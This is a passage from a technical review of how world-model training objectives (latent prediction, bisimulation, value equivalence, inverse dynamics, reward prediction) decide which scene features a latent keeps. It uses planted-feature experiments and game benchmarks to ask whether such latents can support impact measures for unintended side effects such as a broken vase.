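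The proof takes three steps. First, the regulariser fixes the distribution P of the latents, and with it their entropy H(P). Second, they assume that the predictor's errors are Gaussian, with the same variance v in each of the k latent numbers. The squared error is then kv, and the mutual information between consecutive latents is

H(P) − (k/2) ln(2πev) − constant

Since only v differs between encoders, the encoder with the smallest prediction error also has the most mutual information. Third, the latent and the full set of features it represents determine each other, so the same result holds for the features. Without the assumption of Gaussian errors, minimising the loss maximises only a lower bound on the mutual information.

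Maximising this information is the same as minimising the sum of two terms:

H(Yₜ₊₁(S) | Xₜ) + I(Xₜ; Yₜ₊₁(S) | Yₜ(S))

The first term, aleatoric uncertainty, is how uncertain the set's next values remain given the whole current observation Xₜ. The second, predictive leakage, is how much the rest of the observation would improve a prediction made from the set alone. A random light adds to the first term but can reduce the second by more.

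Suppose the latent can hold two bits and the scene has four one-bit features. The light is red or green at random in every frame, and the cyclist rides in the next frame exactly when the light is green now. Two shop signs are independently lit or unlit, and each has an 80 percent chance of staying the same from one frame to the next.

| Pair in the latent | Aleatoric uncertainty (bits) | Predictive leakage (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
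|---|---|---|---|
| Light and cyclist | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Both signs | 1.44 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Light and one sign | 1.72 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Cyclist and one sign | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The light's colour doesn't help predict its own next colour, and whether the cyclist is riding doesn't help predict whether they will ride next. Ranking features one at a time would therefore put both below the signs, even though they are the best choice as a pair. If each sign instead had a 90 percent chance of staying the same, the signs would be the better choice, with 1.06 bits compared with 1 bit for the light and cyclist.

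When features evolve independently and have equal entropy, the theorem reduces to ranking them by how predictable each one is, so it agrees with the earlier accounts in the cases they were designed for. It also fits the planted-feature experiment in which Pendharkar's JEPA lost a random cue that determined the reward, because the cue did not help predict anything else in the scene.

### Tests with image collages

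Levy and colleagues tested their account on collages of small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. They controlled which parts of each collage helped to predict which others, and limited the latent to three numbers, too few to hold even these simple scenes. They then used probes to test whether the contents could be recovered from the frozen latent, where chance accuracy was 50 percent.

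One experiment imitated the traffic light. In each frame, a new photograph replaced one of two photographs, and a patch of 4 by 4 pixels in an image of 64 by 64 (0.4 percent of the area) turned red or green at random. With probability q, the patch's colour determined which photograph would be replaced next. As q rose from 0 to 1, the probes recovered the colour more accurately, although the next colour remained unpredictable. So even a latent of three numbers can keep a very small object if it is useful for prediction.

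In another experiment, four photographs formed two pairs, A with B and C with D. A photograph could reappear in its partner's position in the next frame, and neither pair helped to predict the other. Raising only the probability that C's photograph would reappear at D, from 0.6 to 1, made the latent represent C and D better and A and B worse. By the same mechanism, a latent could stop representing a vase because an unrelated machine in the room started to run more regularly.

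Group size can also affect what the latent keeps, even when the group is highly predictable. Levy and colleagues enlarged one group from 2 photographs to 16 while keeping its average predictability the same. The latent had previously represented the group's members better than the competing pair, but now represented them less well than that pair. This result is less certain than the other two because the photographs also shrank as the group grew, and with the weakest regulariser only one run in three showed the reversal.

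They also tried to steer what the latent keeps by adding a loss for reconstructing a coarse version of photograph C. This improved the representation of D as well, even though the loss did not include D. At the loss's largest weight, the probes recovered D almost as accurately as C. This could help an impact measure cover objects that nobody has listed. For example, a loss that targets wet patches on the floor might also help the latent keep information about the vase whose water causes them. But the latent would keep less about features unconnected to either, and the experiment used a single training run per setting.

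The collages confirm the direction of the predicted effects. Their size in a 192-number latent trained on a robot's camera images is unknown.

### Vases that break rarely or never

When the predictor also receives the agent's action, there is less uncertainty about anything the action affects. Levy and colleagues infer that action-conditioned models should favour the features an agent affects, but say this has yet to be tested. Their closest experiment gave the predictor photograph C as an extra input, standing in for an action that affects feature D. The latent represented D better when C reappeared in D at least 75 percent of the time, but worse when it did so 60 percent of the time.

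If the inference holds in general, it helps impact measures, because a vase that the robot can break is such a feature. But there are two reasons to expect less. The first is that action-conditioned models have already failed in this way. Sobal and colleagues' predictors received the actions and still lost the controlled dot, and Zhang and colleagues' models learned to ignore the actions on DROID. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because a still background and a perfectly controlled object both add nothing to the sum of uncertainty and leakage, so sets built from either can tie for the best.

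The second reason is that knowing the action helps very little in predicting rare events. Suppose the vase is broken in 5 percent of frames, breaks once in every 2,000 frames, and never mends within a recording. Whether it is broken then carries 0.286 bits of information per frame. Given the current frame, only about 0.006 bits of uncertainty remain about whether it will be broken in the next, so knowing the action can remove at most that much. For an arm that moves in one of eight random directions in every frame, knowing the action removes 3 bits, about 500 times as much. Conditioning on actions therefore favours what the agent changes constantly, which is mostly its own body.

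However, rarity alone doesn't put a feature at a disadvantage. The vase's current state predicts about 98 percent of the information in its next state, so encoding it uses the latent's capacity very efficiently. Features that stay constant within a recording but differ between recordings, such as scenery, compete for the same capacity and reach 100 percent. The latent should therefore keep the state of a rarely broken vase when it has spare capacity, but may discard it when varied scenery could take up all of that capacity.

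By contrast, if a vase is whole in every frame of the training data, its state carries no information, takes up no capacity and has no effect on the loss. Every encoder represents that state in the theorem's sense, because a constant can be recovered from any latent. But nothing in training makes the latent change when the vase breaks for the first time. The predictor has a similar gap. Kim points out that a model trained only on observed transitions need not learn what would happen under other actions.

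Designers could partly close the first gap without recording any accidents. If a vase is already broken at the start of some recordings, its condition varies between recordings but stays constant within each one. Latent prediction favours this kind of feature, so the latent might then distinguish whole vases from broken ones, and a penalty computed from camera images after the damage could register it. But the training data would still contain no examples of a robot breaking a vase, so the model might not predict the damage while the agent was choosing its actions.

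## Theory and tests: what training on reward may discard

Latent prediction favours features that help to predict the next latent, while training on reward favours features that can affect the reward, now or later. Proofs in work on bisimulation and value equivalence show that an agent can discard every feature that can never affect the reward and still act optimally. Several methods remove such features on purpose, because agents often perform much better in cluttered scenes without them.

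### States with the same future reward

Two states are bisimilar if both lead to the same rewards, whatever the agent does next. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, use a recursive definition. It sorts states into groups so that any two states in a group meet two conditions:

- each action earns the same immediate reward in both states
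- each action has the same probability of leading to any given group from both states.

Suppose the robot's reward depends only on the box's position, and the box moves the same way whether the vase is whole or broken. Grouping states by the positions of the robot and the box then satisfies both conditions, and each group contains states with a whole vase and states with a broken one. A latent that records only the group therefore contains no information about the vase.

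A bisimulation metric turns this grouping into a distance:

d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ [(1 − c) |r₁ − r₂| + c W(P₁, P₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for action a in the two states, P₁ and P₂ are the distributions of the next state, and c is a number between 0 and 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance, measured with d itself, that probability has to move to turn P₁ into P₂. For states that differ only in the vase, the first term is zero, and the next states also differ at most in the vase. The largest distance D between any such pair is therefore at most cD, so D must be zero.

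Even damage that does affect the reward may barely change the distance if the effect comes late. Suppose the spilled water lowers the robot's reward by δ in every step, starting n steps after the accident. The distance is then cⁿδ. With c = 0.9 and n = 50, that is about half a percent of δ.

Deep Bisimulation for Control, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, trains an encoder so that the distance between two latents matches a version of this metric for the agent's current policy. If training succeeds, an impact measure based on these distances penalises the robot only for changes that affect its own future reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that the latent keeps every feature that causally affects the reward, so an encoder trained for walking should also work for running. But they say it will not work for picking up objects, because objects probably don't affect a reward for walking and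 the encoder will ignore them.

In return, the method offers robustness. In a driving simulator with realistic images, its agent drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from the images and 107 for DeepMDP, another agent with a learned latent. The encoder placed views with an obstacle on the right close together, whether the obstacle was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. A driver has to avoid all three, so driving doesn't require telling them apart, but the harm from a crash would depend heavily on which one the car hit. In simpler control tasks with plain backgrounds, a reconstruction-based agent generally did best.

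Learned bisimulation latents can keep more than the theory requires. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) reports that they can capture noise correlated over time, as a by-product of learning to predict the next latent. A broken vase stays broken, so the latent might retain the damage in the same way, but the bisimulation loss doesn't require this. Conversely, *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation encoder to a latent-prediction model to suppress visual features irrelevant to the task, which could remove a vase that latent prediction had kept.

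### Models that only need the right values

A world model can also represent the vase and be wrong about what happens to it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors of this kind are harmless. Many planning methods repeatedly apply the Bellman update

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

where the policy π chooses the action a, s′ is the next state, v is a function that scores states, and γ discounts the future. A model is value equivalent to the real world, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if it gives the same update for every combination of them.

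Suppose the robot's shortcut always gets the box to its goal but breaks the vase 90 percent of the time. Every function in the chosen set gives the goal a score of 10, whether or not the vase is broken. The expected score after taking the shortcut is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10. A false model in which the vase never breaks also gives 10, so it is value equivalent.

Adding a function that equals 1 if the vase is whole and 0 if it is broken means the false model is no longer value equivalent, because the function's expected value after the shortcut is 0.1 in the real world and 1 in the model. Grimm and colleagues prove that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer and fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. They also prove that a model that is right for some functions is right for all their weighted sums. Once these sums cover every function of the box's position, adding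 more functions of that position gives no information about the vase.

A sequel, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires a model to get only the value functions of policies right, under the agent's actual reward. If no policy's value depends on the vase, the model can assign the vase any behaviour. This holds even if the set of policies contains every possible one, including one that smashes vases deliberately. More varied behaviour therefore doesn't force the model to be right about the vase, but a reward that depends on the vase does.

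An agent that plans with such a model provably still finds the best policy for the real world. In a test on a small grid of four rooms, one of these models included many diagonal moves that the real environment did not allow. The errors balanced out, so every policy still had the right value. They might not balance out in an impact measure that compares predicted states.

The same paper shows that, under a smoothness assumption, reducing a slightly simplified version of MuZero's loss also reduces an upper bound on the model's value error for the agent's current policy. Grimm and colleagues then trained MuZero on the value functions of its past policies as well, which improved its median score across 57 Atari games. These value functions all depend on the same game score, so training on them doesn't require the model to represent anything that never affects that score. MuZero's latent may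 still contain such information, because the loss doesn't penalise it.

### Separating the task from the distractors

An experiment by Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, shows why researchers want world models to discard information. They trained small, medium and large versions of Dreamer's world model for a task in which a simulated cheetah runs. Model size hardly affected the scores when the background was plain, but with a complex background the scores were much lower and rose with size. The task required the same information in both cases, so they concluded that the complex background was taking up most of the model's capacity.

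"Learning Task Informed Abstractions" argues that predicting reward is not enough. For example, the movement of a humanoid's centre of mass is enough to predict its reward for moving forward, but choosing its next action may require its full pose. The method therefore trains two world models together. The task model has to predict the reward, while the distractor model learns features that do not reveal it. The two models jointly reconstruct the image, but the policy receives only the task model's latent. This agent outperformed Dreamer in control tasks with video backgrounds and DreamerV2 in six Atari games.

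A vase that doesn't affect the reward belongs in the distractor latent, so the method doesn't discard it. The distractor model also receives the agent's actions, so in principle it could learn to predict that the vase will break, and designers could compute an impact penalty from its latent. But it learns by reconstruction, so it could easily miss a small or rarely broken vase.

The tests provide little evidence about side effects. In one environment, the agent has to move a block to a goal among other blocks, but it could not knock them aside because Fu and colleagues had turned off collisions. They expect that the task model would include objects that collide with the target, since these would count as task-relevant. That might protect a vase in the path of the box, but probably not one that the robot's elbow brushes off a shelf.

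*Denoised MDPs* describes two versions of its method. The stricter one keeps only what is both controllable and relevant to reward, while the more permissive one removes only exogenous features. Wang and colleagues used the permissive version in their main experiments because the stricter one took longer to train and sometimes performed worse. The table shows average scores over three simulated control tasks. An agent given the true state instead of images scored about 910.

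| Scene | Dreamer | Task Informed Abstractions | Denoised MDP | Deep Bisimulation for Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 849 | 770 | 801 | 297 |
| Video background | 228 | 407 | 598 | 188 |
| Video background, noisy sensor | 212 | 261 | 563 | 80 |
| Video background, shaking camera | 99 | 152 | 254 | 68 |

With a video background, the denoised model scored more than twice as high as Dreamer. This is strong evidence that discarding some information helps, but the agent controls none of the distractors in the table. The gains come from removing exogenous features, and the most successful of the four methods is designed to keep everything the agent can affect, including the bird. These results therefore give no reason to discard the vase. They also don't show that bisimulation is a good way to achieve robustness, since Dreamer scored higher than the bisimulation method in every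 row. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) reports less favourable results for Denoised MDPs, with only moderate performance and higher variance when distractors are present.

Even the more permissive version could leave the vase out of the part of the latent that the policy uses. Its loss penalizes information in that part more heavily than information in the part the policy ignores. If the vase never breaks in the training data, it is like any other background object, and the model can get a lower loss by storing it in the ignored part. An impact penalty computed from the part the policy uses would then miss the vase.

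It might be better for a world model to represent the task and side effects in separate parts. In the stricter version of Denoised MDPs, the part for reward-irrelevant features also receives the agent's actions, so it could in principle predict the bird's flight. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) goes further and splits the latent into four groups, one for each combination of controllability and reward relevance. On tasks without distractors, its agent scored 14 percent higher than the pretrained world model it was built on. The vase would belong in the controllable, reward-irrelevant group, and an impact measure could read that group directly. But *CausalDreamer* builds the groups from a frozen latent trained by reconstruction, so a vase missing from that latent would be missing from all four groups.

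*CF-JEPA* uses no reward and separates the latent only by controllability. It uses just the controllable part for control, so it can filter out a moving background without treating the vase as irrelevant. Whether the controllable part includes the vase still depends on how often the robot affects it in the training data.

### Filtering the image

Some newer methods filter out parts of the image before or during training. Before the encoder receives an image, *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) divides it into an 8-by-8 grid and dims the cells that the agent seems not to need. One loss term penalises total attention. An inverse-dynamics term stops the model from dimming everything by requiring it to recover the robot's action from what remains. The decoder redraws only the filtered image.

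With distracting backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 490 over six tasks and DreamerV3 averaged 397. With plain backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 averaged 777, although Islam and Huber describe the two as matched. On Walker Run, one of the six tasks, TaskSense scored 474 and DreamerV3 scored 724. In the cheetah task, TaskSense attended to the cheetah's legs and suppressed even the torso.

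A vase that helps neither to recover the robot's actions nor to achieve the task is unlikely to pass this filter. The model also uses its previous latent to choose which cells to dim, before it has processed the new image. If a vase falls in a dimmed cell, the fall cannot make the model attend to that cell in that frame. Unlike Task Informed Abstractions, TaskSense has no second latent where designers could look for the vase. Islam and Huber acknowledge that features useful for predicting actions may differ from those that matter for long-term reward. The features that matter for side effects are likely to differ even more.

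*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MaskLAM, a method that learns from videos without action labels and applies a mask to the loss instead of the image. One network infers a latent action from two frames, and another uses it to predict the next frame. A pretrained segmentation model finds the agent's pixels, and only prediction errors on those pixels count toward the loss. On control tasks with distractors, the average return was 36 percent of an expert's, compared with 8 percent for the same approach without masks. On robot-arm tasks with distractors, masking raised the success rate relative to the expert from 64 to 83 percent.

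Fechner and colleagues leave the rest of the image visible to the networks because the agent may interact with objects outside the mask, such as a cup near a gripper, and listing all such objects in advance is impractical. Designers of impact measures have the same problem. But the loss ignores errors on the cup's pixels, so the latent action only has to describe how the gripper moves and can omit that the cup broke. Masking the input instead of the loss worked about equally well in their tests, so the scores give little evidence that seeing the surrounding objects helped.

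The meaning of "task-relevant" varies between these methods. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines a latent as task-centric if it preserves what is needed to predict the robot's own physical state, such as its joint positions. Information about a broken vase would qualify only if the vase affected how the robot moves. The model has a second part that helps to reconstruct the features of a pretrained image encoder, and that part might retain information about the vase.

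Agents that work with text can filter similarly. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), learned programs turn an agent's observations into a few variables and discard the original text. For one household task, the variables are the agent's location, the places it has searched, the target's location, what it is carrying and the phase of the task. There is no variable for a broken vase, but designers can read the program and see what is missing, which is much harder with a list of 192 numbers.

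### What would be sufficient for an impact measure?

Kate Rakelly and colleagues asked the corresponding question about control in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* They call a latent sufficient if an agent can learn and represent the best policy from it. They studied three objectives that do not use reward. The first maximises forward information, which is how much the current latent and action together reveal about the next latent. A latent that fully maximises it is sufficient. The second objective is the same but leaves out the action, and the third is inverse dynamics. The second and third can both produce insufficient latents.

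Similarly, a latent is sufficient for an impact measure if any two states that share it have the same deviation from every baseline. A bisimulation latent can be sufficient for control but not for measuring impact, because it can merge states with whole and broken vases without changing the best policy. Forward information is more promising because it doesn't depend on the reward. A latent that fully maximised it would serve both a robot rewarded for protecting the vase and one rewarded for moving the box. But this requires a latent with enough capacity to encode everything predictable, and training data in which vases break.

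Value equivalence suggests a less demanding approach, which is to train the model on more functions, such as the auxiliary rewards in attainable utility preservation. Suppose a room contains 20 breakable objects, each either whole or broken. There are 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, and determining the true model completely would take at least that many independent functions. But 20 functions, one for each object, are enough to determine each object's probability of surviving any given action, provided that the policies cover all the actions. By the result on weighted sums, they are also enough for any measure that sums the expected damage to each object.

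It is hard to choose the functions without a list of the objects. Random functions of the image would cover objects nobody had thought of, but they can favour large objects. If a function sums the pixel values, each multiplied by an independent random weight with variance 1, breaking the vase changes the function's output by a random amount with variance n × c². This is the same area times squared contrast that led models trained on reconstruction to leave out small objects. Functions defined on objects instead of pixels could give a small vase as much weight as a wardrobe, but the model would first have to recognise the vase as an object.

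## Experiments with planted features

A probe on a robot's latent can only test for variables that somebody thought to measure. In a synthetic world, the experimenter generates every image from a short list of variables and so knows everything the latent could leave out. The experimenter can also plant a feature, decide whether the agent controls it and whether the reward depends on it, and compare how well latents trained with different objectives preserve it.

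### One bit in the corner of an image

Pendharkar planted a single bit in images of 12 by 12 grey pixels. A 3 by 3 patch in one corner shows the bit, and four wave patterns drift behind it in a fully predictable way. The bit either toggles with the agent's action or is a new coin flip at every step, and the reward either depends on the bit or does not, which gives four worlds. In the world where the agent controls the bit but the reward does not depend on it, the bit is the counterpart of the vase.

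Each objective was used to train the same encoder architecture, with a latent of 128 numbers, on 20,000 transitions. A linear probe was then trained to predict the bit from the frozen latent. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and Pendharkar counts the bit as retained if accuracy is at least 0.75. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Training objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Exogenous, relevant | Exogenous, irrelevant |
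|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA with actions | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA with an inverse-dynamics head | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, informative actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| JEPA with reward prediction | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Pendharkar's argument is about the exogenous bit that determines the reward. JEPA lost this bit, and so did every reward-free variant of JEPA when the actions were random. Enlarging the latent from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised JEPA's accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. Training the model to predict reward as well restored the bit, with accuracy reaching 0.77 when 2 percent of the transitions had reward labels and 1.00 when only 5 percent did.

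Training on reward does not help the model capture the vase's counterpart, on which it scored 0.51, the same as plain JEPA. Pendharkar counts this as a strength, and says that the inverse-dynamics head selects features by the wrong criterion for control, because it uses capacity on a bit that earns no reward. For an impact measure, controllability is much closer to the right criterion. But the inverse-dynamics head was unreliable. Its average score of 0.67 comes from one run that scored 1.00 and two that stayed near chance.

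The perfect score for inverse dynamics may also depend on how the training data was collected. Pendharkar trained that model on data from an agent that mostly took the best action, so the actions themselves could carry information about the bit. With random actions, the model's accuracy on the exogenous, relevant bit fell from 1.00 to 0.52. Pendharkar does not report the same check for the controllable, irrelevant bit.

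Reconstruction kept the bit in all four worlds, but this is weak evidence about small objects. The patch fills 9 of 144 pixels, or 6 percent of the image. That is about 28 times the share a 3-by-3 vase would fill in a 64-by-64 image. The bit also takes each value about half the time, which gives it the largest variance it can have. And a latent of 128 numbers barely compresses an image of 144 pixels.

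In a single run on the exogenous, relevant bit, Pendharkar also measured the distance between the average latents for the bit's two values, after rescaling. It was about 2.0 for reconstruction and 0.1 for JEPA. A side-effect penalty based on latent distance would hardly change in response to such a small shift in JEPA's latent.

### Losing what the agent controls

On Pendharkar's controllable bits, JEPA did no better with actions than without them, although Levy and colleagues expected actions to help a latent keep whatever the agent affects. The current bit and the action together determine the next bit, so a good predictor would predict it without error, but the probe's accuracy stayed at chance.

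There are several possible explanations. The drifting waves are as predictable as the bit, so the theory does not predict that the encoder will keep one over the other. Toggling may also be hard to learn. When actions are random, neither the current bit nor the action alone helps predict the next bit. Until the network has learned to combine the two, the bit looks like noise, and the encoder can lower its loss by dropping it. This would also fit the all-or-nothing results of the inverse-dynamics head. The theory also describes an encoder that has reached the lowest possible loss under a regulariser that fixes the distribution of the latents, whereas Pendharkar trained for 4,000 steps with a looser safeguard against collapse.

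Toggling can't be the full explanation, because models also lose objects that the agent only moves. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on images of two balls. A white ball moves by itself and bounces off the walls, while a red ball moves only in response to the agent's actions. For many pairs of images, they compared the distance between the two latents with how far each ball had moved. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and almost exactly zero for the red one. When six balls moved by themselves, the correlation was close to zero for those balls as well.

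This correlation measures how strongly a ball's position affects latent distance, not whether a probe could recover the position. In a robot-arm task with a cube, the correlation was only 0.02, but LeWorldModel's plans still succeeded 66 percent of the time. For a penalty based on latent distance, the correlation may be more useful than a probe result. In the world with two balls, such a penalty would respond to the white ball and ignore the red one, even though the agent controls only the red one.

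Zhu and colleagues repaired the latent by training a small extra network to read the balls' positions and sizes from it, transformed so that the order of the balls doesn't matter. On the shortest planning task, success rose from 1 percent to 92 percent. The correlation rose to 0.43 for the red ball and fell from 0.42 to 0.33 for the white ball. Someone has to choose the objects and supply their positions during training, so the method can't protect an object that nobody chose.

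### Three games

Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, ran a broader comparison on three simple games:

- In Pong, the player moves two bats that strike a ball, and a scoreboard counts the points.
- In Dino, a dinosaur has to jump over cacti and loses a heart when it hits one.
- In Golf, the player steers a ball past moving bars and a turning cross, over a wood texture.

Each game has only six to eight variables besides velocities, while the latent has 192 numbers, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why the latent leaves variables out. Starting states and actions are random and independent, so a probe can't easily predict one object's position from another's.

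The table shows the errors of a strong nonlinear probe, averaged over three runs. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The untrained encoder has random weights. The inverse-dynamics model is the one Ivashkov and colleagues proposed.

| Feature | Untrained encoder | LeWorldModel | LeWorldModel, tuned | Inverse dynamics | MotionJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
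| Pong: bats (player moves them) | 0.093 | 1.002 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Pong: ball | 0.143 | 0.999 | 0.163 | 1.001 | 0.005 |
| Pong: score | 0.115 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 1.002 | 0.004 |
| Dino: dinosaur (player moves it) | 0.116 | 0.983 | 0.751 | 0.028 | 0.006 |
| Dino: cactus | 0.833 | 0.769 | 0.990 | 0.434 | 0.011 |
| Dino: hearts | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.787 | 0.006 |
| Golf: ball (player moves it) | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.909 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
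| Golf: bars | 0.857 | 1.002 | 1.001 | 1.000 | 0.095 |
| Golf: cross | 0.296 | 1.001 | 1.002 | 0.986 | 0.083 |
| Golf: wood texture | 0.653 | 0.084 | 0.110 | 1.003 | 0.033 |

With its default settings, LeWorldModel lost the object that the player controls in all three games, even though its predictor received the player's actions. In Pong it kept the score and nothing else. (Karmann and colleagues write at the start of their paper that it keeps the bats too, but in their measurements this is true only after tuning.)

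The untrained encoder held far more information about the Pong ball than either LeWorldModel or the inverse-dynamics model, so training removed information. In Dino, Karmann and colleagues tracked how this happened during training. The probe's error on the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps, then rose to 1.0 by step 20,000 as the latent came to encode the sky, the hearts and the clouds. The problem was not visible in the training loss. The model had evidently been able to represent the dinosaur, which supports the idea that slow features outcompete others during training.

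Tuning the weight of LeWorldModel's regulariser helped much more in Pong than in Dino or Golf. Karmann and colleagues tried ten weights in each game. The best one cut the average error from 0.658 to 0.061 in Pong, from 0.394 to 0.282 in Dino and from 0.763 to 0.760 in Golf. The best weights were 100, 2 and 0.1 respectively, so a weight that works well in one game may work badly in another. They also needed the true variables to choose these weights.

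### What inverse dynamics misses

The inverse-dynamics model had the opposite problem in Pong. Its latent kept the bats almost perfectly, because their movement reveals the action, but lost the ball. Since the player affects the game mostly through the ball, an impact measure computed from this latent would register the bats' movement but miss most of the player's effect.

The hearts in Dino are the closest thing in these games to a record of damage. Their number drops when the player fails to clear a cactus, and then it stays down. The inverse-dynamics model mostly left them out, with an error of 0.787, while LeWorldModel kept them, with an error of 0.012. LeWorldModel's bias towards slow features, which made it leave out the dinosaur, probably helped here, because lasting damage is itself a slow feature. This fits with another of Pendharkar's tests, in which JEPA recovered an exogenous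 bit perfectly when the bit always kept its previous value. The hearts are an easier case than a vase that is whole at the start of every recording. Episodes start with different numbers of hearts, so the variable differs between recordings even if no collision happens. The hearts are also so visible that the untrained encoder already had an error of only 0.031.

Ivashkov and colleagues' experiments show how closely the latent follows what the agent controls. In one, the agent moves one dot on a white canvas while another dot moves at random. The latent has 64 numbers, but it varied significantly in only two directions, which matched the controlled dot's two coordinates, so the random dot's position was lost. In another, the image shows a triangle that can move and turn. A decoder trained afterwards on the frozen latent drew a sharp triangle when the agent's actions could turn it, but a blurred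 blob when it turned at random. The angle was equally visible in both cases, but the latent recorded it only when the agent could control it.

An agent moves these dots directly, whereas it usually breaks a vase by touching it with something else. The block in PushT is a better comparison, because the agent can only move it by pushing. Nonlinear probes recovered the block's position well from the inverse-dynamics latent (an R² of 0.98), but its angle less well (0.88, against 0.99 for a version trained with LeWorldModel's regulariser). With linear probes, the scores for the angle were 0.66 and 0.93. So the objective preserved much of what the agent affected indirectly, but it preserved the angle worst of the quantities tested.

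*Inside-JEPA* (2026) applies an inverse-dynamics loss to a part of the latent meant for relations between objects. The loss favours relations such as contact and containment, because changes in them often reveal which action a robot took, but it doesn't protect relations whose changes don't reveal the action. It probably wouldn't protect the relation between a vase and its shelf if the vase wobbles off some seconds after the robot bumps into it. Ivashkov and colleagues accept that their method may discard information unrelated to the actions, and they "consider this a feature rather than a bug".

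### Predicting visible change

MotionJEPA adapts inverse dynamics by predicting the visible change instead of the action. It subtracts each image from the next, and a second encoder compresses the difference into a short list of numbers. A small network then predicts that list from the latents before and after the change. This favours anything that visibly changes, whoever caused it, and this part of the training needs no action labels. A separate term, LeWorldModel's regulariser, preserves still and slow features.

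With one group of settings for all three games, every error in the table stayed below 0.1. Errors were larger for latents the model predicted five steps ahead: 0.122 for the Pong ball, 0.243 for the cactus and 0.348 for the cross in Golf. The predicted latents matter for impact measures because an agent has to foresee damage to avoid it.

This is the most promising result here for representing a vase that the reward ignores. When a vase breaks, the difference image shows it, even if the robot's action gives no sign of it. But the second encoder also has limited capacity and learns from typical differences. If vases break in one frame out of thousands, it could ignore the event, as the first might. The experiments don't test whether it ignores such rare events, because everything that moves in these games moves often, apart from the score and the hearts.

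### Properties that no single image shows

Some damage is invisible, such as a crack in a cup that looks whole but will break at the next touch. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied similar hidden properties in PokeWorld, a simulation in which a robot finger pushes an object. The object's mass, drag and stiffness vary between recordings but do not affect how it looks. Stiffness also barely affects how the object moves, but it changes the force that the finger senses on contact.

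The model encoded stiffness only when it had to predict touch. When touch was only an input, a linear probe for stiffness had an R² of −0.01, which is no better than guessing the average. When the model had to predict touch, the R² was 0.43 without touch as an input and 0.50 with it. Nonlinear probes gave nearly the same results. A network trained directly to estimate stiffness from the raw sensor data reached 0.78, so the data did contain the information. Tan and colleagues explain that a model trained on squared error predicts the average outcome, so encoding a property lowers the loss only if that property shifts the average of something the model has to predict.

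As this explanation implies, replacing latent prediction with pixel reconstruction did not help with stiffness, because a decoder can't preserve a property that makes no difference to the image. Without touch as a target, the R² for stiffness was −0.01 in the only run.

The weight of brief events in the loss also mattered. Tan and colleagues normally gave frames with contact four times the weight of other frames in the touch loss. In single runs, the R² for stiffness fell from 0.49 at that weight to 0.31 at equal weight, 0.10 when contact frames had a quarter of the weight of other frames, and zero when they had no weight. The training data included the frames that reveal stiffness in every run. Designers with a few recordings of breakages might therefore get more from them by giving the breakage frames more weight, if they can find those frames.

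Predicting further ahead also helped. With a strong regulariser, models that saw only images and predicted one step ahead had an R² of 0.05 for the object's position. When they also predicted 4 and 16 steps ahead, the R² rose to 0.90. With a weaker regulariser, it rose from 0.85 to 0.99.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

One of Tan and colleagues' tests is very close to what an impact measure computes. From the same starting state, the model predicts where the object will end up if the finger pushes it and if the finger applies no force. The difference between the two predictions is the predicted effect of the push. They score this predicted effect with an error that is 0 if it is exact and 1 for a model that always predicts no effect.

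The standard model received the object's position and velocity but had an error of 0.68, higher than the 0.51 from always guessing the average effect. Extra training targets made the object's mass much easier to read from the latent (R² rose from 0.10 to 0.48), but the error rose slightly, to 0.72. Even a model that received the true mass, drag and stiffness had an error of 0.65. A model can therefore have a variable in its latent, or receive it as input, and still predict an action's effect poorly.

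How the forecast was trained mattered more. Tan and colleagues froze one of the models and trained new networks on top of it, using the same examples. A network trained to predict future latents had an error of 0.34, and one trained directly on the difference between pushing and not pushing had an error of 0.19. Training on the difference could be useful for an impact measure, but it requires the outcomes of both choices from the same state. A simulator can provide these by replaying a scene, but a robot that knocks over a vase in a kitchen can't also observe what would have happened if it hadn't.

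### From small worlds to robots

Some of these failures also occur in less artificial settings. Karmann and colleagues took four standard simulated tasks and replaced their plain backgrounds with a wood texture that stayed fixed during each recording but differed between recordings. LeWorldModel's plans then succeeded in 20 percent of attempts on average, compared with 77 percent for an inverse-dynamics model, 82 percent for MotionJEPA and 86 percent for the two methods combined. On PushT, LeWorldModel's success rate was 4 percent. Zhu and colleagues had measured a rate of 91 percent on a plain background, though with a different training setup.

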